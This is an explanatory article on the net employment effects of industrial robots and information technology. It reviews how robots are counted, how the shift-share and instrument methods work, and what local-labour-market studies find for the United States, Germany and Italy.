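# Do robots and information technology create or destroy jobs on balance? Evidence from cities, regions and countries

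## What the studies measure and how

Industrial robots and information and communication technology (ICT) are among the technologies economists study most often when they ask whether machines reduce the number of jobs. In *Technology and jobs*, Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022) trace the fear that machines destroy jobs to the Luddites, who smashed textile machines during the first Industrial Revolution, and to David Ricardo and Karl Marx, who thought machinery could make workers redundant at least for a time. They find little evidence that technology has caused widespread unemployment over the centuries, though particular groups of workers have lost a great deal. Since the 1980s, better data have let economists estimate the effects of particular machines, with conflicting results. Studies find clear job losses in local areas of the United States and gains in Japan, while most estimates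 that pool many studies are close to zero.

The dispute is over a technology's net employment effect, meaning the jobs it creates minus the jobs it destroys across a whole area or economy. Counting jobs only at the workplaces that install the machines can give a very different number.

### From one plant to the whole economy

Suppose a plant employs 100 workers to make steel bed frames. The owner installs welding robots, and 70 workers can now make the same number of frames. Economists call this loss of 30 jobs the displacement effect, in which demand for labour falls because machines take over tasks that people did.

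Each frame now costs less to make. If the owner cuts the price and sales rise by a fifth, the plant needs 84 workers, so 14 of the 30 jobs come back. Households that save money on a bed can spend it at shops and restaurants, which might add 8 jobs. Together, these 22 jobs are the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production increases output and spending. Someone also has to program and maintain the robots. If a specialist firm nearby employs 5 people to do this, those 5 jobs are the reinstatement effect, the demand for labour that comes from new tasks. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), a study of local labour markets in the United States, cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to local firms that install, program and maintain them.

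The economy as a whole has lost 3 jobs (30 lost, 27 gained). If the households' extra spending supported 15 jobs instead of 8, the total would be a gain of 4. If the plant took its new customers from a rival without robots, and the rival laid off 10 people, the original loss of 3 would become a loss of 13. Counting only the plant's own workers would show a loss of 16 jobs in all three cases.

These gains are not guaranteed. A firm with few competitors may not lower its price, as Hötte and colleagues point out, and people with higher incomes may not spend the extra money. Hötte and colleagues also use slightly different names for the effects, "replacement", "reinstatement" and "real income", and they define reinstatement more broadly to include jobs at suppliers and at firms that buy the cheaper product.

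Acemoglu and Restrepo put the balance into an equation. In their model each industry's output requires a range of tasks in fixed proportions, and robots can do a share θ of them. When θ rises, employment L in an industry in one area changes by

d ln L = −dθ/(1 − θ) + (1/α) d ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) d ln P

where Y is the area's total output, P is the price of the industry's product, α is the weight of the tasks in production as against other capital, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different industries. The first term is displacement. If robots could do 20% of the tasks and can now do 25%, it equals −0.05/0.80, a fall of about 6%. The second term is the productivity effect. The third is a shift of demand towards the automating industry, whose price has fallen, at the expense of other industries. The equation has no term for new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo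 treat in other work.

The productivity effect in this model is larger when robots save more money, so robots that save little can reduce employment more than robots that save a lot. A robot that costs only slightly less than the worker it replaces still displaces that worker, but it hardly lowers the cost of production, so it adds little output that would create jobs elsewhere.

### Counting robots

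Most research on robots relies on a single source, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. The IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that handles things and moves along at least three axes. This includes welding and painting arms but excludes looms, lifts and conveyor belts, which have only one purpose. The wheeled carts that carry goods around warehouses count as service robots. In *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, an assessment of the database, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) therefore advise readers to treat the robot count as a proxy for automation in general.

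Each year the IFR asks nearly all robot suppliers how many robots they installed in each country and industry. It uses figures from national robot associations to check the answers and fill gaps. Nobody counts the robots in use, so the IFR estimates their number. For every country except Japan, it adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that each robot stays in service for exactly 12 years (Müller 2025, in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook). A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate, but some cheap robots now on sale may last less than five.

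By this method, the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, its summary of the 2026 yearbook. That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, 354,000 (59%) of them in China. The next largest totals were in the United States (almost 38,500), Japan (about 36,200), South Korea (30,000) and Germany (just under 25,000). The IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

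Robots are concentrated in a few industries. In the data that Acemoglu and Restrepo used, carmakers and their suppliers had 38% of all robots, electronics 15%, plastics and chemicals 10%, and metal products 7%. Newer purchases are spread more evenly. Müller's *World Robotics 2025* attributes 24% of the world's 2024 installations to electronics, 23% to the automotive industry and 16% to metal and machinery. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics firms in China installed 96,400 robots in 2025, the automotive industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Estimates from the 1990s and 2000s therefore reflect car plants to a large extent, and they may not apply when electronics factories buy as many robots as carmakers do.

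Sources report robot density in two units that are easy to confuse. The IFR divides robots by manufacturing employees, and its *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 per 10,000 and a South Korean figure of 1,066. Local studies usually divide by workers in all industries, which yields much smaller numbers. On that measure, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and western Europe added 1.6.

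The IFR database has weaknesses that affect nearly every study built on it. The most serious is that many robots have no recorded industry. Jurkat and colleagues find that, on average across countries and years from 1993 to 2019, 45.2% of a country's robot stock is classed as "unspecified". Small countries push that average up, and in western and northern Europe it is 27.9%. The share has also dropped sharply since 2005. Sometimes the supplier did not know the customer's industry. In other cases the IFR withholds it because antitrust rules forbid publishing any figure based on fewer than four companies. The IFR then moves the robots to a less specific class and reports zero in the original one. Researchers who need industry figures must either drop the unclassified robots or spread them over industries by assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, they assign robots to the wrong towns.

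Robot figures for the United States are not broken down by industry before 2004. Only eight countries, all European, have an industry breakdown for the whole period since 1993: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Norway. The American figures also include Canada and Mexico until 2010, and before 2004 they cover only the member companies of the North American robot association. Studies of American robots in the 1990s therefore have to rely on robot adoption in the same industries in Europe.

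The IFR also counts every robot as one unit, whatever its size or quality, so a machine from 1993 counts the same as one from 2019. Jurkat and colleagues note that a count adjusted for quality would have grown faster. The data exclude robots that manufacturers build for their own plants. The Japanese series breaks between 2000 and 2001 because the earlier figures include single-purpose machines that the IFR excludes elsewhere. This makes the database a poor guide to Japan, the country with the longest history of heavy robot use.

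### Counting computers, software and connections

ICT covers computers, software, telecommunications equipment and internet connections. Economists measure most of it in money, because items as different as a laptop and a payroll program can't usefully be added up as units. National accounts record what firms and governments spend each year on computing equipment, communications equipment and software. To turn this spending into a stock of ICT capital, statisticians take last year's stock, subtract an allowance for wear and obsolescence, and add the new investment. They also adjust for quality, so if this year's computer costs the same as last year's but works twice as fast, they count it as more capital. The size of the stock therefore depends a good deal on the price index they use.

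Studies of the internet more often use broadband coverage, the share of households or premises in an area that could get a connection of a given speed. Researchers often prefer coverage to take-up, the share that subscribe, because subscribing depends on income and on having a job, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. However, a town can have full coverage but few firms that do anything new with it.

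These measures have no common unit, so a larger number in one study does not mean that its technology matters more. One study may estimate the change in employment for each extra robot per thousand workers, another for a 10% rise in ICT capital, and a third for the arrival of broadband.

### Regressions, descriptions and input-output tables

Most of the evidence comes from regressions. A regression compares many areas, industries or firms and estimates how much employment differs, on average, for each extra unit of technology, after allowing for other measured differences such as the age and schooling of the population. If the differences in technology arose for reasons unrelated to local employment, the estimate can support a claim that technology caused the differences in employment. But it misses effects outside the units it compares. Hötte and colleagues warn that studies limited to some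 firms or industries cannot capture jobs that the technology creates in others.

Descriptive studies record what happened to employment as a technology spread. They often split the change into parts, such as those associated with higher output per worker and with higher demand. These studies can cover a whole country and show when and where jobs disappeared, but they cannot show what would have happened without the technology. If factory employment falls by 10% while the number of robots doubles, imports or a recession may have caused the fall.

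Input-output studies use a table of what each industry buys from and sells to every other industry to trace the effects of a change in one industry through its suppliers and customers. They can include jobs in workplaces without robots and estimate the total effect on employment across the economy. That estimate depends on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the table itself, commonly that each industry keeps buying its inputs in the same proportions.

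### Robot exposure and the need for an instrument

Regressions on local areas face a practical obstacle: the IFR does not publish counts for anything smaller than a country. Researchers get round it with a shift-share design, which combines the change in each industry nationally (or abroad) with each area's earlier mix of industries. The result is the area's robot exposure:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

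Suppose the car parts industry gained 50 robots per thousand workers nationally and no other industry gained any. A town with 10% of its jobs in car parts then has an exposure of 0.10 × 50, or 5 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 1. If the employment-to-population ratio, the share of residents with a job, falls by one percentage point more in the first town than in the second, the comparison implies that each extra robot per thousand workers lowers the ratio by a quarter of a point. Actual studies compare hundreds of areas at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 19 industries and take the job shares from a census before the recent advances in robotics, because later shares would already reflect robots' effect on employment.

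Exposure is a prediction based on the assumption that, for example, a town's car-parts makers automate at the same pace as the industry elsewhere. It also reflects anything else that affected the car-parts industry in the same years. If American car sales boom, carmakers may buy robots and hire workers at the same time, which makes robots appear to be good for jobs. Robots can also appear to cause job losses that they did not cause, as when bad labour relations push an American industry both to shrink and to automate.

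Researchers set such cases aside by using an instrument, a source of variation that predicts robot adoption but has no other connection with local employment. The usual choice is adoption by the same industries in other rich countries. If European carmakers also bought many robots, the likely reason is that robots had become better at building cars, not that there was a dispute in Detroit. The researcher first uses the foreign figures to predict how much each area would automate, then relates employment only to that predicted automation.

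The method fails if a shock hits the same industry in all these countries at once. For example, Chinese competition could shrink furniture-making in both Europe and America and drive the surviving firms to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede this and check for such shocks. They find that industries that adopted more robots did not, on the whole, face more import competition or offshoring, and that the more exposed areas were not already following different trends between 1970 and 1990. These checks can rule out only the rival explanations that researchers have thought of and can measure, so they provide much less assurance than a randomised experiment would.

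### Two towns

Even with a perfect instrument, a local study measures only a relative effect, the difference between more exposed and less exposed areas. It does not measure the aggregate effect, the change for the country as a whole, which can have the opposite sign.

A hypothetical country has two towns, Easton and Weston, each with 10,000 adults, 6,000 of whom have jobs. Easton's factory installs robots and the town loses 100 jobs, so its employment-to-population ratio drops from 60% to 59%. The national result then depends on what happens to employment in Weston, which has no robots.

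| What happens in Weston | Easton | Weston | Relative effect (Easton minus Weston) | Aggregate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper goods leave households more to spend locally | −100 jobs | +100 jobs | −2.0 points | 0 |
| The same, but stronger | −100 jobs | +150 jobs | −2.5 points | +0.25 points |
| A rival factory loses orders to Easton | −100 jobs | −50 jobs | −0.5 points | −0.75 points |

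The local comparison looks worst in the second row, where the country gains 50 jobs, and mildest in the third, where the country loses the most. A regression on the two towns measures only the gap between them, so it misses any gain or loss that both share. Comparisons of firms have the same defect, since a robot-using firm that grows by taking orders from its competitors widens the gap without raising total employment.

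Migration can also hide some of the job loss. If the 100 people who lost their jobs leave Easton, the town has 5,900 jobs for 9,900 adults, and its employment ratio recovers to 59.6% even though no jobs have returned.

To estimate the national effect from the gap between towns, a researcher has to assume how the towns affect each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a trade model in which robots in one area lower the prices that other areas pay and raise capital income that all areas share. They estimate a national job loss about half as large as the local one. A different assumption about how much the lower prices raise employment elsewhere would change the national estimate but not the local one.

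## The United States: robots and job losses in local labour markets

The best-known evidence that robots reduce employment comes from the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared changes in employment and wages across 722 mainland commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. Areas more exposed to robots lost jobs relative to less exposed areas, and this finding has held up in most of the tests that they and others have run on data from those years. Their estimate of the national job loss is much less certain. Two studies that follow the same areas up to 2016 find that the local losses stopped, or even reversed, after about 2010.

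### The exposure measure

Acemoglu and Restrepo took their instrument from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern of adoption might be a poor guide to the American one. For each of 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing, they calculated the "adjusted penetration of robots" (APR) in each country and averaged the five results:

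APR = (M₂₀₀₇ − M₁₉₉₃)/L₁₉₉₀ − g × M₁₉₉₃/L₁₉₉₀

M is the number of robots in the industry, L is its employment in thousands, and g is the growth of its output between 1993 and 2007. The first term is the number of robots added per thousand workers. The second subtracts the robots the industry would have bought just to keep up with the growth of its output. If an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers and ends with 25, while its output grows by 40%, then four of the 15 added robots only keep pace with output, and the APR is 11. The adjustment makes little difference outside electronics, because most industries had few robots in 1993.

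Each area's exposure is Σ ℓ × APR, where ℓ is an industry's share of local jobs in 1970. Using 1970 shares also avoids the temporary ups and downs of American industry in the 1980s.

This European-based figure is the instrument. The measure of American exposure has the same form but uses American robots and job shares from 1990. Because the IFR has no American industry figures before 2004, Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the increase from 2004 to 2007 to cover 14 years. This method is crude, but the main employment estimate hardly changed when they used a different one.

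Exposure to robots varied widely across the country. On the European-based measure, Pittsburgh had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, which is roughly the increase for the United States as a whole over the period. Detroit had about nine more than West Palm Beach, Florida.

### The local estimate

For each extra robot per thousand workers, an area's employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.6), and its hourly wages fell by 0.77%. The employment figure covers only private-sector employees, but Acemoglu and Restrepo get broadly similar results when they include the self-employed and government workers. For wages, they compare workers of the same age, sex, education and race, because losing low-paid jobs would otherwise raise an area's average pay even if nobody got a rise.

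These estimates control for region, population, schooling, industry, competition from Chinese imports and the share of jobs made up of routine tasks. The most important control is for textile and paper firms, which bought few robots but were shedding workers for largely unrelated reasons. Without this control, areas with low exposure to robots look worse, and the estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30% smaller, though still clearly negative.

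The size of the effect also depends on the years covered:

| Period | Employment-to-population ratio | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 points | −1.19% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 points | −1.60% |

All the figures are for one more robot per thousand workers. Whether the period starts in 1990 or 2000, extending it to 2014 makes the employment loss smaller and the wage loss larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the affected areas kept falling relative to wages elsewhere, and that cheaper labour then brought back some of the jobs. They treat 1990–2007 as the main period because it ends before the Great Recession, which hit some areas much harder than others for reasons unrelated to robots.

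### Who lost work

Within manufacturing, the losses were in the industries that bought the most robots: cars, plastics and chemicals, metal products, basic metals, electronics, and food and drink. Employment in other manufacturing industries did not change significantly. The losses fell mainly on routine manual workers, such as machinists, assemblers, welders and material handlers. The employment ratio fell by more for men (0.57 points) than for women (0.34 points). Men lost jobs mostly in manufacturing, while women lost them mostly in other sectors.

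Employment fell at every level of education up to a bachelor's degree. Acemoglu and Restrepo had expected people with master's degrees or doctorates to gain, as they had from computers, but found no gain. No occupation grew enough to offset the losses. About three-quarters of the people who were out of work because of robots had stopped looking for a job, so the unemployment rate reflects only a small part of the job losses. Some people may have moved away, but the estimates of migration are imprecise.

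Manufacturing accounts for only about a third of the fall in employment. Most of the rest was in construction, shops and personal services, which do not use industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute these losses to a fall in local spending. A welder who loses a job, for example, eats out less and puts off building an extension. This is plausible, but any slump in a factory town would produce the same pattern, so the losses outside manufacturing do not help to show that robots were the cause.

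Acemoglu and Restrepo built a second exposure measure from the growth of information technology (IT) capital in each industry. Adding it to the regression barely changed the estimate for robots. Unlike areas with more exposure to robots, areas with more exposure to IT capital did no worse in employment than other areas, and their wages rose slightly faster. Their model predicts this result because much IT equipment displaces nobody and makes workers more productive at tasks they keep. But they had no foreign instrument for IT capital, so the estimates could be hiding job losses if industries that were growing anyway bought more computers.

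### Earlier trends and the car industry

If the exposed areas were already in decline before robots arrived, the comparison would wrongly attribute some of that decline to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by relating exposure after 1993 to changes in employment between 1970 and 1990. In their main version, the relationship is almost exactly zero (0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.07). When they give every area equal weight regardless of population, it is −0.22 points, which is not statistically significant but is large enough to leave some doubt about the smaller areas. Controlling for each area's earlier trend barely changes the estimate for 1990–2007.

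Output in three industries that bought robots (cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products), measured by value added, grew by between 2% and 4% a year from 1992 to 2007. Falling demand for their products is therefore unlikely to explain their job losses.

The car industry is a more serious problem. An area's share of jobs in car-making explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots, so the comparison is largely between car towns and other places. A shift-share estimate is a weighted average of the estimates each industry would give on its own, and the weight on the car industry ranges from 50% to 90% in different versions of the regression. Anything else that hurt car towns in these years could be mistaken for an effect of robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their results may be sensitive to such shocks. For example, American car production was moving towards newer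 plants in the South. Because the job shares date from 1970, the instrument assigns the exposure to the older car towns that were losing this work. Comparing areas within the same part of the country removes some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

The best way to check whether the result depends on the car industry is to separate its robot exposure from that of other industries. Using the European-based measure directly, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment ratio by 0.46 points in car-making and by 0.37 points in other industries. The second estimate is less precise, but its confidence interval, a fall of about 0.14 to 0.60 points, excludes zero. The result also holds when they drop the ten most exposed areas, which include Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan. Car towns therefore provide most of the evidence, but the job losses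 were not confined to them.

The dominance of one industry also makes it hard to know how precise the estimates are. The usual calculation allows areas in the same state to be alike but treats areas in different states as independent. But car towns in Michigan and Delaware share the same shocks, so they provide less information than unrelated places would. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel proposed a correction in 2018. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it and found no systematic change in their standard errors.

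This correction to the standard errors works well only when there are many industries with unrelated shocks. Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, used almost the same design for 2004–2016 and calculated that their 19 industries carried about as much information as two. The correction made their standard errors far smaller than the usual ones, which they took as a sign that it understated the uncertainty. The car industry also dominates the estimates for 1990–2007, so their true margin of error may be wider than published.

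### Do the losses reverse at high exposure?

A standard regression fits a straight line, which assumes that the tenth robot per thousand workers does as much harm as the first. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), of the University of Coimbra in Portugal, tested this assumption in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages* by adding the square of exposure to regressions on Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. They argue that robots become cheaper relative to workers over time, so the savings from each robot grow and the productivity effect may eventually outweigh displacement. In several of their regressions the relationship is U-shaped, with employment falling as exposure rises and then starting to recover.

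Where the recovery appears, it mostly comes at levels of exposure that hardly any American area has reached. In the simplest regressions for 1990–2007, the turning point is a little over eight robots per thousand workers, while average exposure is 1.6 and the maximum is about nine. With the full set of controls, the bend in the curve is no longer statistically significant. In the regressions that use the European instrument, the bend is significant but the turning point lies beyond the range of the data. The turning point falls within the range in some regressions for periods that begin in 2000 and in some that separate cars from other industries. When Sequeira and colleagues leave out the most exposed 1% of areas, the bend is again not significant, so the evidence for it comes largely from a few car-making towns.

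At the turning point, the total job loss is greatest, and beyond it each extra robot reduces the loss. An area just past that point has still lost far more jobs than an area with no robots. If the turning point is at eight robots per thousand workers, an area would need about 16 to recover all the lost jobs. The replication is some evidence that the harm from each extra robot shrinks as robots spread, but it does not show that any area gained jobs from them overall.

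### From a local loss to a national one

The estimate of 0.39 points becomes a number of jobs by simple arithmetic. One more robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, because not everyone works. Dividing the fall in the employment ratio by the number of robots per person gives

0.0039 ÷ 0.0006 = 6.5

which Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as about six jobs per robot. Put another way, the United States added about 120,000 robots, and the estimate implies a loss of 756,000 jobs if the local effect held everywhere. With the smaller estimate for 1990–2014 and the 180,000 robots added over that longer period, the loss is about four jobs per robot. These figures include the shop and building jobs that disappear when factory workers have less to spend, so they do not mean that one machine does the work of six people.

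The local effect did not hold everywhere, because cheaper goods and shared profits can create jobs in areas with few robots. To estimate these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which areas sell goods to one another but produce services only for their own residents. They took most of the model's numbers from other research. For example, they assumed that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it can perform, at 30% lower cost, and that households spend a quarter of their money on goods traded between areas. The two remaining unknowns were how readily people stop working when wages fall and how readily the supply of robots and installers expands when demand rises. They chose values for these that made the model reproduce the local estimates of 0.39 points and 0.77%, then used the model to estimate the effect on the whole country.

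Each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This amounts to a loss of about 400,000 jobs from 120,000 robots, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The estimates for 1990–2014 show a fall in the employment ratio of 0.15 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, which amounts to 420,000 jobs lost from 180,000 robots, or about 2.3 jobs per robot.

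This step depends on several assumptions. Goods travel between areas at no cost, so every household benefits equally from lower prices. Capital moves freely to wherever it earns most. Wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. People are also very willing to stop working when pay falls. The value Acemoglu and Restrepo obtain implies that a 1% fall in the purchasing power of wages reduces employment by about 6%, which they describe as in line with how employment and wages move together in the short run across the whole economy. Finally, installation firms cannot expand quickly, so they keep part of the savings from robots by charging higher fees instead of passing those savings on in lower prices. If prices fell by more, employment elsewhere would rise by more and the national loss would shrink.

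Acemoglu and Restrepo report that their national estimate changes little when they vary several of the assumed numbers within reasonable limits. But all those variants use the same basic model, and changing the model has made a large difference. The local estimate was 0.37 points in their 2017 working paper and barely changed in the published article. Their preferred national estimate in the working paper was a loss of 0.34 points, or 5.6 jobs per robot, with a lower figure of 0.18 points if they counted only the losses in the most robot-intensive industries. The published article replaces both national figures, and its preferred estimate of the loss is about 40% smaller.

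The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the national figure as soon as the working paper appeared. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, Mishel and Bivens (2017) accept the local estimates as being of high quality, but note that the national figure is a simulation and reject two of its assumptions. The first is that the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007, so a lack of spending did not affect the number of jobs. The second is that supply and demand alone set wages, with no role for unions. If robots weakened unions and so lowered pay, people might leave work because of the lower pay, but the model would count this as a fall in demand for labour. Mishel and Bivens also note that unemployment rose in the exposed areas, which should not happen in a model where everyone who wants work at the going wage can find it.

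The published article addresses part of this criticism. Its national figure is lower, and its model counts the jobs that cheaper goods create in other areas, which was one of Mishel and Bivens's main concerns. The model still omits unemployment, which they also criticised. Including it would not necessarily make the estimated effect of robots more favourable. Mishel and Bivens say that robots may shift income to wealthy owners who save more of it, and the resulting fall in spending could make the national loss larger.

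They argue less convincingly that decades of automation without rising unemployment are evidence against a national job loss. By their own comparison, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell by 5.4 points between 2006 and the low point of the Great Recession. An effect of 0.2 points would be too small to detect among swings of that size. It is also small compared with the effect of trade. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that imports from China lowered local employment ratios by about one point, roughly 2.5 times as much as robots did. The national history is therefore compatible with a loss of 400,000 jobs, no loss, or a modest gain.

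### What happened after 2007

*The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) extends the comparison to later years, covering the same 722 commuting zones in overlapping five-year periods between 2005 and 2016. Areas with more exposure to robots lost jobs in the earlier periods but gained them in the later ones, and the effect on wages also went from negative to positive. The car industry accounts for most of the change. Chung and Lee argue that digital technology and automation in that industry raised productivity and created new tasks for workers, which then helped other local industries through orders to suppliers and higher spending.

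Each industrial robot installed in recent years added 13 to 16 jobs, according to a summary by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank (*each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16*, 2023). That would be a swing of about 20 jobs per robot from the loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1990–2007. New tasks are unlikely to explain such a large change in so few years.

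Altindag and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about disability benefit claims, also find that the losses stopped, but their estimate is much closer to zero. They compared 557 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016 and used European robot adoption from 1994 to 2004 as the instrument. Over the whole period, exposure to robots did not lower the employment ratio, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.02 points per robot. For people aged 55 to 64, employment rose by 0.28 points. When they divide the period up, they find job losses at first, almost no effect around 2010 and gains after that.

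One possible explanation for these results is that early robots took over welding and painting, while later ones needed more people to program, supervise and supply them. Another is that American car sales collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered strongly until 2016, so car towns would have lost jobs and regained them even if no factory had bought a robot. The European instrument cannot separate the two explanations because it mainly identifies areas that make cars. Altindag and colleagues report that 81% of the robots installed in the United States between 2004 and 2016 went to carmakers and their suppliers. They show that the car industry's recovery does not explain the fall in disability claims, but it could still explain the employment results.

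The two later studies also fit poorly with Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation for the smaller loss by 2014. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that jobs came back because wages kept falling, but Chung and Lee find that wages recovered along with jobs. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) supports the more pessimistic view of pay. It uses more than 18 million American CVs to calculate what people in each occupation and area could expect to earn over the rest of their careers, and estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered those expected earnings by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Two-thirds of this came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, such as from the production line into management. If these estimates are right, workers in the exposed areas could still be worse off even if the number of jobs recovers.

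The change after 2007 matters for forecasts. In 2020 Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their estimates to two projections by the Boston Consulting Group. They calculated that the American employment ratio would fall by 0.6 percentage points if the world's stock of robots rose slightly less than threefold between 2015 and 2025, and by 1 point if it rose fourfold. They warned that the response might change as robots became more common. The world's stock did roughly triple, but the calculation assumes that each robot reduced employment by as much after 2015 as it had between 1990 and 2007. The American estimates that run to 2016 give little support for that assumption, and they end before most of the robots now in use were installed.

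## Germany and Italy: factory losses and gains in services

*German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) reports 7.6 industrial robots per thousand workers in Germany in 2014, against 1.6 in the United States. Germany added about 130,000 robots between 1994 and 2014. If each had eliminated 3.3 jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate for the United States, about 430,000 jobs would have disappeared. The published version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to Germany and finds no net loss. In areas more exposed to robots, factories employed fewer people but service firms employed more. Italy, which has the second-largest stock of robots in Europe, also shows no clear net loss, but the Italian estimates are much less precise and show no general gain in services.

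### The German estimates

Dauth and colleagues used social security records, which show each employee's workplace, occupation and pay from year to year but leave out civil servants and the self-employed. They compared 402 counties between 1994 and 2014, counting a part-time job as half a job. The German robot figures are broken down by industry for the whole period, unlike the American ones.

Exposure was based on each county's mix of 25 industries in 1994. The average was 4.6 robots per thousand workers, but three-quarters of counties were below that. The highest figures were in Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. The instrument was robot adoption in seven other European countries. The main estimates control for the age, sex, education and nationality of the workforce, the shares of nine broad industry groups, trade with China and eastern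 Europe, and investment in ICT.

One more robot per thousand workers had these effects:

| Employment | Change, 1994–2014 | Usual 95% range | Corrected 95% range | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.07% | −0.20 to +0.34 | −0.28 to +0.42 | +0.3 |
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | −0.78 to −0.15 | −1.04 to +0.11 | −1.7 |
| All other sectors | +0.72% | +0.08 to +1.37 | −0.17 to +1.62 | +2.0 |

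The corrected range uses a method by Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales that allows for industry shocks shared by distant areas, as does the correction applied to the American estimates. The last column comes from separate regressions on the employment-to-population ratio, so its figures cannot be calculated exactly from the percentages.

The factory loss and the gain elsewhere are both statistically significant on the usual calculation, but neither is after the correction. The estimated effect on total employment is close to zero, with a wide margin of error. In the regressions on the employment ratio, the range runs from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of between four and five. This excludes a local loss as large as the American one (6.5 jobs per robot), but not a loss half that size.

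The 2017 version estimated a loss of 2.1 factory jobs per robot. Multiplied by the number of robots added, this came to about 275,000 jobs, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period. The published version lowers the loss to 1.7 jobs per robot and drops the national total, which would be about 220,000 by the same arithmetic. Both totals treat a relative effect as a national one. The published version also introduced the corrected ranges and uses the industries for which the IFR reports robots, whereas the 2017 version relied on assumptions to divide those robots among 72 narrower industries.

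Most of the loss in manufacturing employment must have occurred after 2007, because the estimated fall for 1994–2007 is only 0.13%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 2017 version even found a significant fall in total employment between 2004 and 2014. The United States had the reverse pattern, with losses before 2007 and none after about 2010. The difference is more likely due to how the two countries' car industries fared during and after the Great Recession than to a change in the robots themselves. A change that made robots better or worse for jobs should have moved employment in the same direction in both countries.

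Earlier trends raise more doubt about the gain in services than about the factory loss. Between 1984 and 1994, manufacturing employment grew slightly faster in the western counties that were later highly exposed to robots, so the later losses do not continue an older decline. But service employment was also growing faster in those counties before most of the robots were installed. When Dauth and colleagues control for growth in the earlier decade, their estimate of the gain outside manufacturing in western counties falls from 0.68% to 0.54%.

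### Fewer new workers, not more dismissals

German factories reduced employment mainly by hiring fewer people. In the more exposed counties, people who worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant 20 years later but less likely to have moved to another factory, and these two effects nearly cancel out. More than four-fifths of the net loss in manufacturing jobs was among people who had not worked in the sector in 1994, mostly young people who started work later. They found fewer openings in factories and took jobs in services instead.

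Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared a worker in an industry that added 26 robots per thousand workers with one in an industry that added 5.5. Over 20 years, the more exposed worker spent 171 more days at the original plant. Most of that extra time was in a different occupation. The county figures suggest these new occupations involved less routine work and typically paid better.

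Workers in the more exposed industries also earned more at their original plants, but roughly in proportion to the extra days, so the results are not evidence of higher daily pay. Lower earnings at other employers offset this gain, leaving a small and statistically insignificant effect on total earnings. Some groups did much worse than average. In the same comparison, the more exposed machine operators lost a total of about 41% of one year's earnings over the 20 years.

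The 2017 version found a significant loss of earnings for the average exposed worker. It suggested that unions and works councils, which represent employees within a firm, had accepted lower pay in return for job security. The published estimates support this explanation less, because they show job security without a clear fall in average earnings.

Young people in exposed counties also changed their education. For each extra robot per thousand workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. A graduate who starts in services may well earn more than an apprentice who starts in a factory. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have benefited in the long run, but they did not follow these new workers' earnings.

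Business services, which include IT, cleaning and security, accounted for nearly 90% of the gain outside manufacturing. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained little, and construction hardly changed. The extra demand therefore came mostly from firms rather than households with more money to spend.

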